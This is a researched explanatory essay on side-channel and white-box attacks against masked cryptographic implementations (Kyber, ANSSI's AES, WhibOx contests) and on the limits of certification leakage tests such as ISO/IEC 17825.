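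In *Breaking a Fifth-Order Masked Implementation of CRYSTALS-Kyber by Copy-Paste*, Dubrova, Ngo and Gärtner attacked a version of Kyber that splits its secret into six shares, called fifth-order masking. They knew of no publicly available Kyber software with more than two shares. Bos, Gourjon and colleagues had described some in *Masking Kyber* (2021) but not released it. Dubrova and colleagues therefore took the two-share software by Heinz and colleagues and extended only the routine they planned to attack. Their result applies to that routine, not to a complete product.

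The routine processes a secret 256-bit message from which the two computers derive their shared key. It expands each bit of each share into a number made up entirely of 0s or entirely of 1s, and processing the two kinds of number draws noticeably different amounts of power. Anyone can encrypt a message with the device's public key, so the researchers could send the device messages they already knew and record its power use. For each number of shares, they used 30,000 of these recordings to train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to predict the message bits. They didn't give it the values of the shares, so it had to learn when each share leaked and how to combine the leaks.

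Earlier work had trained networks directly on up to four shares. The researchers found that this hardly ever worked with six, so they copied part of a network already trained on five shares, extended it to a sixth and continued the training. They also altered the encrypted messages so that each bit in turn moved to a position where the chip leaked more strongly, which required recording four traces per message.

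With four traces, they recovered the whole message 79 percent of the time against two shares, 40 percent against four and 0.56 percent against six. The last figure is so low because the network predicted each bit correctly about 98 percent of the time and all 256 bits had to be right (0.98^256 is less than 0.01). Repeating the measurements five times and taking a majority vote on each bit raised the success rate against six shares to 87 percent. The slides for their talk, *How We Broke a Fifth-Order Masked Kyber Implementation by Copy-Paste* (Dubrova, Ngo and Gärtner, 2023), give the total as 20 traces. They believe voting worked so well because the chip draws new masks for every run, which makes the errors in repeated measurements more independent.

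Adding four shares therefore multiplied the number of traces needed by about five, not counting training. Such a modest increase is to be expected on a chip with little noise. The attack used all six shares, so it did not refute the claim of fifth-order security. A tester who had trained the networks from scratch could have concluded in good faith that the attack was impractical.

### What a proof guarantees

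Proofs about masking usually use the probing model, which *Private Circuits* (Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, 2003) introduced. The attacker may read the exact values on up to *t* wires, and the designer has to prove that no choice of *t* wires reveals anything about the secret. If the readings contain no information about the secret, no way of processing them helps the attacker. By this standard, one set of three values that together reveal something about the secret is enough to refute Schramm and Paar's claim for every order from three upwards.

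Coron and Spignoli's *Secure Wire Shuffling in the Probing Model* gives the running time of standard masking as growing with the square of *t*, the number of probes it protects against, so protecting against twice as many probes takes about four times the work.

People also make mistakes in proofs. Three years after helping to break Schramm and Paar's scheme, Rivain and Prouff presented a scheme for any order in *Provably Secure Higher-Order Masking of AES* (2010). Working with Coron and others, they later found a flaw in the step that replaces old masks with new ones (Coron et al., 2015, *Higher-Order Side Channel Security and Mask Refreshing*). The flaw allowed an attack of little more than half the order that the scheme was supposed to resist.

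The original probing model also left out glitches. Nikova, Rechberger and Rijmen (2006) addressed them with threshold implementations, which divide a circuit into blocks so that no block receives all the shares of any secret. If *a* and *b* each have three shares, multiplying them produces nine products, each combining a share of *a* with a share of *b*. The designer can sort these into three blocks, where one uses only the second and third shares of each secret, another the first and third, and the last the first and second. Because each block lacks one share of each secret, its glitches can't depend on all the shares of *a* or *b*, whatever order the signals arrive in. Nikova, Rijmen and Schläffer simulated a three-share S-box from another cipher, Noekeon, and found it resisted power analysis even with glitches.

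*Higher-Order Threshold Implementations* (Bilgin, Gierlichs and colleagues, 2014) extended the method to higher-order attacks. In 2016, Vaudenay emphasised that the original guarantee covers only attacks that use the average power of one isolated circuit. It does not cover several circuits in a row, or attacks that, for example, average the square of the power. Waddle and Wagner had proposed squaring the measurements two years before the first threshold implementations.

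Later researchers used computers to check such proofs. Checking every set of wires quickly becomes infeasible, because a circuit with 1,000 wires has about 166 million sets of three and eight trillion sets of five. Programs can instead verify small building blocks and then check that the designer has joined them according to rules that preserve security. *Hardware Private Circuits* (Cassiers et al., 2021) proved the security of building blocks that designers can join freely at any masking order, even with glitches, and used them in a tool that checks the design code of a complete cipher.

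A machine-checked proof of order *t* guarantees that no set of *t* observations of the design, as described to the checking program, reveals anything about the secret. This holds for the real device only if the masks are truly random, the description includes every physical effect that could mix the shares, and the manufactured chip or compiled software matches the design that was checked. The proof doesn't cover attacks that combine *t* + 1 observations, and the defence against those depends on noise.

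In *Security Analysis of Higher-Order Boolean Masking Schemes for Block Ciphers*, Piret and Standaert considered an attacker who learns, without noise, the exact total number of 1s in the masked S-box output and its masks. These counts would reveal nothing about the key only if every S-box entry had the same number of 1s, which would make the cipher mathematically weak. They concluded that masking cannot provide security by itself, although it may do so when combined with enough noise or other countermeasures. An evaluator can find out how noisy a particular chip is, and whether its shares really leak separately, only by measuring it.

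## A protected AES that passed its leakage test

In 2019 ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, published the source code of an AES program for the ARM Cortex-M4, a processor common in small devices. The program combines two kinds of masking with shuffling. In a preliminary leakage test, ANSSI found no data-dependent leakage in up to 100,000 traces. Bronchain and Standaert (2020), in *Side-Channel Countermeasures’ Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations*, then recovered the full key with fewer than 2,000 traces.

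ANSSI meant the code for research and teaching, and did not claim that it would pass certification. But the code's developers had academic and industrial experience. *The AES library*, part of the documentation for the open-source encrypted USB drive WooKey, names the code as the project's protected AES. In their talk slides, Bronchain and Standaert welcomed the release because researchers lacked realistic examples of well-combined countermeasures.

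### Two masks and a random order

ANSSI's program adds a multiplication to ordinary XOR masking. It multiplies the secret byte *x* by a random nonzero byte *m*, then XORs the result with another random byte *a*. The chip handles *a* and the masked byte, (*m* × *x*) XOR *a*, but not *x* itself. The multiplication follows special rules that keep the result within one byte and let the program undo it for any nonzero *m*. An attacker who combines only *a* and the masked byte learns whether *x* is zero, but needs *m* as well to learn anything more.

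Before each encryption, the program prepares a masked copy of the S-box and uses it for all 16 bytes of the cipher's working data. It looks up the 16 bytes in a random order. A later step mixes the bytes in four groups of four, in an order chosen at random from only four possibilities. The masks take 19 random bytes per encryption.

### What the two numbers measure

The usual leakage test checks each moment in the trace separately and, like the test of masked Kyber, never combines shares. ANSSI's result is therefore evidence that the masks worked as intended, but it does not measure how many traces an attacker would need to combine the shares.

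Bronchain's 2022 thesis, *Worst-case side-channel security*, points out that the most common leakage test checks only whether the shares leak separately, not whether the chip is noisy enough for masking to be effective.

According to Bronchain, ANSSI's assessment also included basic attacks of first, second and third order, and measurements of how strongly individual shares leaked. The basic attacks had to overcome all the countermeasures at once. In the measurements, some shares stood out clearly from the noise, which prompted Bronchain to study the code. The published assessment therefore already included a warning sign that a pass-or-fail result could not show.

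Bronchain and Standaert dealt with each countermeasure separately. If one countermeasure multiplies the number of traces an attack needs by 10 and another by 20, together they multiply it by 200. But each depends on random choices the chip makes during the run, and processing them also affects the trace. An attacker who can work out a choice from the trace reduces that countermeasure's factor to almost 1.

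The program uses the multiplying mask *m* repeatedly while preparing its table, before the encryption begins. By combining many points from that part of the trace, Bronchain and Standaert identified *m* correctly in all 200,000 of their test traces. They identified the order of the mixing step 98 percent of the time, since there were only four possibilities and the program kept the same order throughout an encryption. The remaining protection was two-share masking on a chip with little noise. They then combined many points for each share, added up the evidence about each key byte over many traces, and had a computer search the most likely keys.

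Bronchain's thesis compares several versions of the attack. The three in the table below all measured both shares during the mixing step. The last column gives the number of traces after which the correct key was among the 2^32 (about four billion) most likely keys, few enough for a computer to search.

| Treatment of the random order | Traces to find the key without a search | Traces to find the key with a search |
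|---|---|---|
| Ignored | more than 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Estimated from each trace | 3,000 | 1,100 |
| Learned by a neural network, together with the shares | 2,000 | 900 |

Estimating which of the four orders the chip used cut the number of traces the attack needed about eighteenfold. Bronchain expected a factor of about 16, because not knowing the order makes each share about four times as noisy, and the attack must combine two shares. Even the version that ignored the order needed only a fifth as many traces as ANSSI had tested.

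### How far apart the numbers really are

The usual comparison of 100,000 traces with 2,000 mixes measurements from two chips. Bronchain and Standaert ran the code on a Cortex-M4 from a different manufacturer and measured its electromagnetic emission. After they reported their results, ANSSI gave them its measurements, and they used the same method to find the key with about 5,000 traces and a search of four billion candidates. The gap was therefore twentyfold on ANSSI's measurements, compared with fiftyfold in the usual comparison.

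The 2,000 traces also exclude the preparation. The researchers first recorded 500,000 traces with known keys and masks to learn how the chip leaked. At their equipment's rate of about 35 traces a second, the preparation would have taken about four hours and the 2,000 traces about a minute. Like Ledger's figure for Kyber, the low number applies only to an attacker who can prepare in advance.

Bronchain and Standaert attribute the result to low noise in off-the-shelf chips and say explicitly that flaws in ANSSI's design were not the cause. Extra shares would have been a demanding remedy, since Bronchain estimates that the same kind of masking would need 18 shares on this chip to withstand attacks with up to 2^64 measurements. He also attacked masked AES software on a smaller processor, the Cortex-M0, and needed fewer than ten traces to break versions with up to six shares.

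### The value of knowing the design

According to Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues in *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*, the two researchers used a single device and a simple measurement setup worth a few thousand euros. They had the source code, controlled the inputs and knew the processor's general architecture, though not its details. During preparation, which evaluators call profiling, they also knew the key and all the random numbers. During the attack, they had to infer the random numbers from the traces.

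Bronchain also tested attacks by an evaluator who lacks some of this information. He gave a neural network the same points in the trace that the successful attacks had used, but not the masks or any information about how the masking worked. None of the neural network attacks succeeded.

He then simulated simpler versions of the problem to find out why. Against ordinary XOR masking, a network trained without the masks did as well as an attacker who knew them during profiling. The multiplication was the difficulty, even when the network received *m* as an input. With four-bit numbers, the network needed about five times as many traces as it did against XOR masking. With eight-bit numbers, as in AES, a hundred times as many were not enough. A person who has read the code can program the multiplication into the attack. In the preprint of their paper, Bronchain and Standaert call such steps "trivial"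 by hand but hard to automate without knowledge of the implementation, even with machine learning. Bronchain grants that the simulations don't show what a network could learn with much more training data.

Giving an evaluator the masks during profiling saves time without necessarily exaggerating the threat. In Bronchain's simulations, an attacker who did not know the masks could eventually build an equally effective attack, but needed more profiling traces. To show how much time the masks can save, Bronchain used them and only 5,000 profiling traces to attack ASCAD, a widely used set of recordings from a simpler, two-share AES. After this profiling, a single trace always left few enough key candidates to search, and the whole computation took less than four minutes on a laptop.

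An evaluator who has neither the code nor the masks also has to search for the right combinations of moments. Azouaoui and colleagues think such an evaluator probably couldn't attack ANSSI's countermeasures separately, so the countermeasures' effects would multiply again.

Design knowledge matters less for some other targets. Azouaoui and colleagues discuss an attack that used about 1,600 intermediate values from an unprotected elliptic-curve program, a type of public-key software. An attacker without the code could guess much of its structure from public libraries. Working out the multiplication routine alone would give the attacker about 46 percent of the useful leakage. Having the source code speeds up the attack, but a strong attack is possible without it.

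### Later attacks on the same code

*Side Channel Analysis against the ANSSI's protected AES implementation on ARM* (Masure and Strullu, 2021) released ASCADv2, a public dataset of 800,000 traces recorded from ANSSI's program, so that researchers could compare attacks on the same measurements. Each trace has a million points. ANSSI's *The ASCADv2 database* reports that a trained neural network ranked every correct key byte first after about 120 traces, and that a second network, which ignored the shuffling of the S-box lookups, needed about 250.

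These networks were trained on recordings labelled with the masks, so their results don't settle Bronchain's question about evaluators without design knowledge. The drop from 2,000 traces to 120 is also not entirely due to better analysis, because ANSSI slowed the chip to 4 MHz for the recordings, while Bronchain and Standaert ran theirs at 48 MHz.

Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues have since automated much of the manual work. Their 2023 paper, *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning*, presented a neural network that works directly on raw traces, so nobody has to select the relevant points. It performed about as well on the protected AES as attacks that specialists had tuned by hand, and the same design also broke several protected elliptic-curve implementations. Adapting it to a new target takes a few hours on a graphics processor. But in most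 of this work, including the AES attack, the researchers assumed full knowledge of the countermeasures during training. They offer the system as a tool for chip designers, who have that knowledge, and say it complements specialists' attacks without replacing them.

Wu, Perin and Picek, in *Not so Difficult in the End*, found an attack that works without knowing the masks. They noticed in the source code that the program uses the same masks for all 16 S-box lookups in an encryption. So if two masked bytes are equal, the secret bytes behind them are equal too, whatever the masks are. This is enough to find relations between the key bytes, and the attack recovered the key in less than a minute on an ordinary processor.

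However, Wu and colleagues had switched off the shuffling. With it on, their attack would have failed with the traces available, and they estimate that it would need about 120 times as many. Their result still suggests that noise was not the only cause. The design used one masked table for all 16 bytes to save computation and random numbers, and this let them bypass both masks. Schramm and Paar's scheme had a related weakness, since every entry in its table shared one output mask.

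An attack is much harder without a device to practise on. Wu and colleagues cite an attack by Cristiani and others that used no profiling and took 100 million traces. That is more than 800,000 times the 120 that ANSSI's network needed, although the two attacks also differed in method.

Claims of success need checking too. *Exploring multi-task learning in the context of masked AES implementations* (Marquet and Oswald, 2023) reported the first models to defeat all the masks in ASCADv2's affine masking, which combines multiplication and XOR. *Scoop* (Rousselot, Heydemann and colleagues, 2025) claimed the first attack on the dataset that did not assume a worst-case attacker.

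*Is it Really Broken?* (Rousselot, Heydemann and colleagues, 2026) examines a recent attack on ASCADv2 that had been presented as the state of the art. It finds that the attack's model had learned nothing from the side channel, the chip's power use. Some intermediate values occurred more often than others in the dataset, and the model had exploited this imbalance. The average rank of the correct key, the usual measure of success, had improved just as it would in a real attack, so an evaluator who relied on that measure alone would have declared the chip broken.

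### Open and closed evaluation

Bronchain sees this history as a reason to publish source code, even though the first version of his and Standaert's attack appeared in 2019, the same year ANSSI released its program. He argues that a closed evaluation can easily overstate security, because the same program would have looked much stronger to an evaluator who had not seen the code.

Secrecy does make attacks harder. In their slides, Bronchain and Standaert mention published attacks on real products, including smart light bulbs and a Tesla key fob, that became straightforward only after a "huge" reverse-engineering effort. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, the difficulty rating of an attack depends partly on the attacker's knowledge of the product. The delay may be enough protection if a secret will be worthless in six months or if the likely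 thieves have little money.

But the work of reverse-engineering a chip falls mainly on the first attacker. Someone who has worked out the design of one chip can use that knowledge against every copy, and a leaked document can make the work unnecessary. An evaluator usually has only weeks, while attackers may have as long as the product stays in use. If the evaluator also lacks the code, the number of traces in the report partly measures how much the evaluator failed to discover. Bronchain accepts that secrecy can delay some attacks by the time it takes to reverse-engineer a product, but thinks it increasingly harms long-term security.

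A manufacturer can also keep the code from the public and still show it to the evaluator. Wu and colleagues say that evaluation laboratories receive source code and hardware details but hardly ever the random masks, because a secure chip gives no outside access to the registers that hold them. They therefore consider attacks that assume known masks impractical even for these laboratories. Azouaoui and colleagues disagree about software, because a developer can give the evaluator a version that outputs its random numbers and remove that function before selling the product. Adding the function doesn't much change how the rest of the program leaks.

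Such an arrangement would give the evaluator most of what Bronchain and Standaert had, without making the design public. But outsiders could not check the evaluator's work. Wu and colleagues found the problem with the shared masks because they could read ANSSI's code, and Rousselot and colleagues could expose the false success because the traces were public.

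## Obfuscated encryption software and the WhibOx contests

Bronchain and Staerdt had ANSSI's source code, but they still had to infer the chip's secret values from noisy measurements. Someone who attacks encryption software on their own phone or computer doesn't have to rely on such measurements, because they can run the program as often as they like, read every value it writes to memory, and change those values as it runs. White-box cryptography is the attempt to write software that keeps its key secret even from this attacker. Companies use it to stop subscribers from copying the keys that unlock films and broadcasts, and to protect payment credentials stored on phones.

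Stanley Chow and three colleagues published the first designs in 2002. *White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues, 2019) explains that such a program carries out the cipher as a long series of table lookups, with the key built into the tables. The designer scrambles each table's output with an encoding, which is a secret, random relabelling of the possible values, and builds the reverse of that encoding into the next table. The encodings cancel out, so the program still gives the right answer, but a single well-encoded table reveals nothing about the key.

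Encoding whole bytes takes a lot of memory because a table that XORs two encoded bytes needs 65,536 entries, and the program needs many such tables. Designers therefore usually encode each byte as two four-bit halves, so each XOR table needs only 256 entries.

Researchers broke every published white-box design for the standard ciphers, but they had to know where each part of the cipher was in the program and how the designer had encoded it. Vendors kept these details secret, obfuscated the code, and changed the design once somebody broke it. Chow and colleagues had themselves conjectured that no long-term defence was possible. Much of a commercial product's value therefore came from the time an attacker would need to reverse-engineer it.

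### Differential computation analysis

In 2016 Joppe Bos, Charles Hubain, Wil Michiels and Philippe Teuwen showed that an attacker could avoid most of this work. They ran white-box programs under tools that programmers normally use to find memory errors, and recorded which memory the programs read and wrote. They treated the recordings as power traces and applied differential power analysis to them. This attack, called differential computation analysis, requires no knowledge of the tables or their encodings. Alpirez Bock and colleagues, including all four inventors, report using it and a related attack to extract keys from four publicly available programs for AES and DES.

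The attack can work even though the program handles only an encoded version of the bit that the attacker predicts, because four-bit encodings are too small to hide that bit well. The original bit is 1 for eight of the 16 possible half-bytes, and so is each encoded bit. The original bit and an encoded bit are uncorrelated only if exactly four half-bytes make both bits 1, which happens for about 38 percent of random encodings. Otherwise the correlation is at least 0.25 in size, which is easy to see in recordings without noise, and the attacker can try all four encoded bits. Alpirez Bock and colleagues proved that when designers use these encodings, the right key guess always produces correlations from a small set of values, so an attacker can recognise it. They also extended the attack to programs that mix the bits of a byte before encoding its halves.

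### Masking without noise

Designers responded by masking the values inside the program, as chip designers had done, but masking is much weaker in software that the attacker controls. One reason is that the program has no reliable source of random masks. An attacker can disable the random number generator, as Bos and Michiels pointed out, so the program has to calculate its masks from the input.

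The recordings also contain no measurement noise, so adding shares doesn't multiply the number of runs an attack needs the way it does on a noisy chip. The attacker still has to find the shares among all the recorded values, and trying every combination takes longer with each added share.

An algebraic attack removes even that difficulty. Goubin, Paillier, Rivain and Wang published it in 2018, and Biryukov and Udovenko described it independently. *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (Goubin, Rivain and Wang, 2020) explains how it works. If a secret bit is the XOR of several shares, then some fixed selection of the recorded bits must XOR to that secret bit in every run. The attacker guesses part of the key and calculates the secret bit that the guess implies for each run, which gives one equation per run. Given slightly more runs than recorded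 bits, the equations will almost certainly have a solution only if the guess is right. A recording of 1,000 bits therefore takes little more than 1,000 runs to analyse, however many shares the designer used.

Biryukov and Udovenko (2018), in *Attacks and Countermeasures for White-box Designs*, also proposed a defence that represents a secret bit *x* as (*a* AND *b*) XOR *c*, so that no fixed XOR of recorded bits gives *x*. This masking is weak by itself. If *a* and *b* are random, *a* AND *b* is 0 three-quarters of the time, and *c* then equals *x*. Ordinary differential computation analysis easily finds such a strong correlation. They therefore suggested combining the new masking with the old kind.

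Others added shuffling, which makes up for some of the missing noise. Bogdanov, Rivain and colleagues (2019) analysed masking and shuffling together in *Higher-Order DCA against Standard Side-Channel Countermeasures* and found that they gave some resistance to attacks that combine several recorded values.

A year later, Goubin and colleagues made those attacks much faster by examining which values the program uses together. A program usually processes the shares of one secret close together, so the attacker can search small clusters of related values instead of the whole recording. Another masking scheme, SEL, was meant to resist both statistical and algebraic attacks. *White-box filtering attacks breaking SEL masking* (Charlès and Udovenko, 2024) broke it with an attack that runs in polynomial time, whereas earlier attacks took exponential time. According to Wikipedia's *White-box cryptography*,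 no unbroken public design for a standard symmetric cipher, such as AES, was known as of January 2023.

### Four contests

Companies were relying on their own secret designs, so a group of researchers set up the WhibOx contest, in which designers could have their programs attacked without explaining how they worked. Under the basic rules in WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge*, anyone could post the source code of a program containing a key of their choice, and anyone else could download it and try to find the key. Both sides could remain anonymous. A program earned points at an increasing rate until someone broke it, and an attacker who broke it received its score at that time.

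| Year | Algorithm | Entries | Longest survival | Unbroken at the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | 28 days | 0 |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | 51 days | 3 |
| 2021 | ECDSA | 97 | 35 hours | 0 |
| 2024 | ECDSA | 47 | almost 5 days | 0 |

Only 13 of the 2017 entries went unbroken for more than a day. Alpírez Bock and Treff found in *Security Assessment of White-Box Design Submissions of the CHES 2017 CTF Challenge* that 37 were ordinary AES programs with no white-box protection. Fully automated differential computation analysis recovered the keys of these 37 and 13 others. Teuwen, one of the inventors of the method, had set up a program to watch the contest website and attack entries automatically, and was "genuinely surprised" at how many were broken.

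The stronger entries are more informative about fixed attack sets. *Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates* (Treff, 2019) tested all the entries with a standard set of attacks, making some manual changes to the programs where the automated versions failed. Of the 13 entries that had lasted more than a day in the contest, 12 withstood every attack tried in the study, although contestants had broken all 12. Another entry resisted the standard automated attacks, and only a second-order analysis that ran for about 16 hours recovered its key. Contestants had broken that entry in 1 hour and 18 minutes.

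Three programs were still unbroken when the 2019 contest closed. Biryukov and Udovenko, who had also written the 2017 winner, wrote all three. They posted them in the last few days before the submission deadline, and the contest ended about three weeks later. The programs had therefore survived for less time than the 2017 winner, which lasted 28 days before someone broke it. Attackers broke all three within about a month of the close.

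Goubin and colleagues describe attacks on all three. They first had to understand about 20,000 lines of code in each, by renaming variables, removing dummy operations and working out the private instruction set the designers had written the cipher in. One program ran 256 copies of the same circuit, apparently with the real key in only one. An attacker who didn't know which copy to watch would have seen a correlation 256 times weaker and needed about 65,000 times as many recordings. The researchers found the right copy by changing values and seeing which changes affected the output. They then recovered 15 of the 16 key bytes from 767 recordings and found the last by trying every possible value. When they combined all the copies instead of finding the right one, they needed 15,000 recordings.

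The 2021 contest switched from AES to ECDSA, a method for signing digital messages, and the entries did far worse. ECDSA uses a new secret number for each signature, and anyone who sees two signatures made with the same number can calculate the key. A white-box program has to derive this number from the message because it can't trust any outside source of randomness. Barbu, Beullens and colleagues (2022) report in *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* that 60 percent of the entries repeated a number somewhere across about 33,000 test inputs. Deliberately causing errors in the calculation revealed the keys of 75 percent of all entries. Thirty entries used the key or the secret number without disguising it, but the error attack still succeeded against 69 percent of the rest. Bauer, Drexler and colleagues (2022) also found such programs especially vulnerable to induced errors in *Attacks Against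 White-Box ECDSA and Discussion of Countermeasures*.

The attackers on Barbu's team did not use differential computation analysis, which had broken many of the AES entries. Recording a whole ECDSA run would have produced many gigabytes of data, so they would have had to find the relevant part of each program by hand. A tester with only the tools that worked in 2017 would have had trouble breaking programs that other attacks broke in hours.

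The latest contest, in 2024, kept ECDSA but let programs take 10 seconds per signature instead of three and use more memory. Attackers again broke every entry. WhibOx lists no later edition and is looking for someone to host the next one.

### What survival time measures

How long a program survives depends on how hard it is to break and on who is trying. Goubin and colleagues know of only one successful attack on the 2017 winner, which they carried out with Paillier and which took a lot of reverse engineering. If that team had not taken part, the contest might have ended with the program unbroken, even though it would have been no more secure.

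The 2024 WhibOx scores suggest the same. The security company IDEMIA had the top-scoring program, with 224.03 points, and a team mostly from BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, came second with 160.15. The same two scores topped the attackers' ranking, but with the BSI team first and IDEMIA second. Attackers receive a program's score at the time they break it, so each team appears to have been the first to break the other's best program. The third-placed attackers never earned more than 48.39 points for a break. If either team had not competed, the other's program would probably have lasted longer.

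A program's score rises with the square of the time it remains unbroken, so an attacker who has found the key can earn more points by waiting to submit it, at the risk that somebody else submits it first. No source reports that anyone did this, but the recorded time is when someone submitted the key, which may be later than when they found it. The program that lasts longest doesn't necessarily win, because fast and small programs earn points at a higher rate. The winning program in 2021 lasted 33 hours, while a slower one by the same designers lasted 35.

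The official pages for 2017 and 2019 mention no cash prizes. In 2021 and 2024, designers and attackers shared $2,000, with $750 and $600 going to the best attackers. These sums would pay for very little expert work, but many of the leading contestants worked for security companies, universities or BSI and had professional reasons to take part. Someone who could use an attack to steal from a payment app would have less reason to reveal it for $600. A program's survival in the contest is therefore weak evidence of how long it would last against thieves, and the same doubt applies when AI developers pay people to attack their filters.

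Survival time can still be useful to a vendor who plans to replace the software regularly. Treff says that the industry's working definition of "secure" is that the software isn't broken within some number of days, and that vendors release a new version before the time runs out. Alpirez Bock and colleagues think this makes sense only for secrets that soon lose their value, such as the key to a live football broadcast. They add that devices with irregular internet access may not receive the updates in time.

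It also requires each new version to be hard to break for someone who has already broken the last. Alpírez Bock and Treff therefore recommend changing the design strategy with every update. The designers of the 2021 winner say that anyone who knew their design could break it easily after reverse-engineering the program. Two of the three programs that survived the 2019 contest were so similar that Goubin and colleagues broke both in the same way. If a vendor had released one as an update to the other, an attacker who had spent seven weeks on the first could have reused the whole method on the second.

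## Certification tests for side-channel resistance

A bank needs to know whether payment cards are secure before it buys them, and it usually relies on a certificate. In the two schemes that dominate the industry, an accredited laboratory tests the product and a government agency oversees the process. Under the Common Criteria, the laboratory attacks the product. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic products, instead refers to an international standard that replaces most attacks on ciphers such as AES with a statistical leakage test.

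In 2020, Azouaoui and colleagues compared these two approaches with a third, worst-case evaluation, which starts by giving the evaluator every possible advantage. Several of them worked for the chip and card makers NXP and Idemia, and one for the French government, so the criticism came from outside universities as well.

### A confidential list and a score

A Common Criteria evaluation checks a manufacturer's security claims. The manufacturer also chooses an assurance level from 1 to 7. A higher level means the laboratory verified the claims more rigorously. It doesn't necessarily mean the product is more secure, though buyers easily misread it that way. A separate grade for vulnerability assessment is more informative about side channels. It runs from 1, for resistance to basic attackers, to 5, for resistance to attackers with high "attack potential".

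For smart cards, the laboratory works from a confidential list of attacks, which an industry working group called JHAS updates as new attacks appear. The scoring method is public. The laboratory rates an attack by the time, expertise and equipment it takes, and by how much knowledge of the product and access to it the attacker needs. It also counts any need for open samples, which are test copies with fewer restrictions than the product on sale. The laboratory scores identification (finding the attack for the first time) and exploitation (using it again) separately, then adds up the points.

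The attack on ANSSI's protected AES took hours of preparation and then about a minute of recording. The scheme scores the two phases separately because a single score for the whole attack would not show how quickly it can be repeated.

The score measures the resources an attack requires, much as some AI researchers now rank safeguards by the resources needed to defeat them. But it reflects only the best attack the laboratory found. Masure (2025), in *Side-channel Analysis of Cryptographic Implementations*, describes the French version of the scheme, which grades security by the people, equipment and money an attack requires. He points out that such a test measures security at the time of certification, and that the product needs a new evaluation when attacks improve.

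For any one product, the list is close to a fixed attack set, because JHAS wrote it before the laboratory saw the product. It is better than most such sets, since JHAS keeps it current and evaluators add their own expertise and can discuss the design with the manufacturer. Still, Azouaoui and colleagues object that nobody gives scientific grounds for including or omitting an attack, and they ask what happens if the best practical attack combines methods in a way that isn't on the list yet. The attack on ANSSI's program was such a combination of known techniques.

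The list also seems to be hidden more from independent researchers, who might notice what is missing, than from the industry whose products it is used to test. This is an inference from the membership of the initiative JHAS belongs to, which includes chip makers, card makers and software vendors as well as laboratories and certification bodies. The secrecy may also have a benefit, since a published list would help thieves.

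### The leakage test, step by step

Staff at the company Cryptography Research proposed the alternative, a set of leakage tests, at a NIST workshop in 2011. Two of the four authors, Jaffe and Jun, had announced differential power analysis with Kocher. According to *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* (Whitnall and Oswald, 2019), the aim was to spare evaluators from trying an ever-growing number of attacks. If the measurements don't depend on the data at all, no attack on them can work, and the evaluator doesn't have to guess which one an attacker would choose.

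The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted a modified version in ISO/IEC 17825, first published in 2016. The standard covers "non-invasive" attacks, which measure a device without opening it. It accompanies ISO/IEC 19790, which defines four security levels for cryptographic products and requires protection against such attacks only at levels 3 and 4.

The main test goes as follows:

1. The tester records many traces while the device encrypts one fixed input, and many more while it encrypts random inputs, always with the same key.
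2. At every point in the trace, the tester averages each group and subtracts one average from the other.
3. The tester divides each difference by its standard error, which is the typical size of the difference that noise alone would produce. The result is called *t*.
4. If *t* is larger than a set threshold, in either direction, the point counts as a possible leak.
5. The tester repeats everything with a second set of traces. The device fails if the same point crosses the threshold in the same direction both times.

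Suppose each group has 5,000 traces, the readings at one point in the trace have a standard deviation of 10 units, and the two groups' averages there differ by one unit. The standard error is the square root of (100/5,000 + 100/5,000), or 0.2, so *t* is 5. This is above the threshold of 4.5 that Cryptography Research had proposed, so the point would count as a possible leak. Noise alone crosses that threshold about once in 100,000 tries.

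The tester can run the fixed-against-random comparison without a theory about which value inside the chip is leaking. In more specific tests, the tester sorts the random-input traces by one bit or byte that the cipher computes, such as a bit of the S-box output. This is the two-pile method of differential power analysis, except that the tester already knows the key.

A failure in the general test doesn't prove that anyone could recover the key, because the difference it detects may come from data the attacker already knows or can't use. If the laboratory then attacks the device, it will find out whether this is the case. A missed leak also matters less to such a laboratory, since one confirmed attack is enough to reject the manufacturer's claim. If the laboratory stops after the leakage test, it has only that test's result to rely on.

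### False alarms

The 2016 edition changed the threshold to allow one false alarm in 20 at each point, instead of one in 100,000. One in 20 is a common convention in other sciences, but it is a poor choice for a test that checks thousands of points and fails a device if any one of them shows a leak.

The second set of traces still leaves a high chance of a false positive in a long trace. At a point with no leak, noise crosses the threshold in the first run with probability 0.05, and in the same direction in the second run with probability 0.025. Both happen with probability 0.00125, or once in 800 points. If the points are independent, the chance of at least one such coincidence in a trace of *m* points is 1 − (1 − 0.00125)^*m*. This chance is 53 percent for 600 points and more than 99 percent for 5,000, the length of the one-millisecond trace in Kocher's early work. Neighbouring points in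 a real trace are correlated, which makes the chance somewhat lower.

Whitnall and Oswald concluded that a laboratory following the 2016 edition exactly would fail almost every device, secure or not. With the original threshold, the chance of a coinciding false alarm stays close to zero even for traces of several million points. Whitnall and Oswald preferred another remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of points tested. For a trace of 1,000 points, this lowers the rate at each point from 0.05 to 0.00005.

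But a stricter threshold also makes real leaks harder to detect, and the number of traces in the standard was already small.

### Missed leaks

Statistical power, which is unrelated to electrical power, is the probability that a test detects a real leak. It depends on the threshold, the number of traces and the size of the leak. Statisticians measure the size as *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the readings. In the example above, *d* is 1/10, or 0.1.

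With *N* traces in total, half in each group, the expected value of *t* is *d* × √*N* / 2. For a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the threshold is about 1.96. An expected *t* of exactly 1.96 would cross it only half the time, so a tester who wants to detect the leak 80 percent of the time needs some margin. The normal distribution gives that margin as 0.84. Setting the expected *t* equal to the sum of the two and solving for *N* gives the general formula:

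*N* = 4 × (*z*_α/2 + *z*_β)² / *d*²

Here *z*_α/2 is the threshold and *z*_β is the margin. For a leak of *d* = 0.01, which statisticians call very small, *N* is 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.0001, or about 314,000 traces. The 2016 edition specified 10,000 traces at level 3 and 100,000 at level 4. It was unclear whether these numbers were for each group or both combined, and for each run or both combined. Even if they were for each group in each run, a level 4 test would have 200,000 traces per run.

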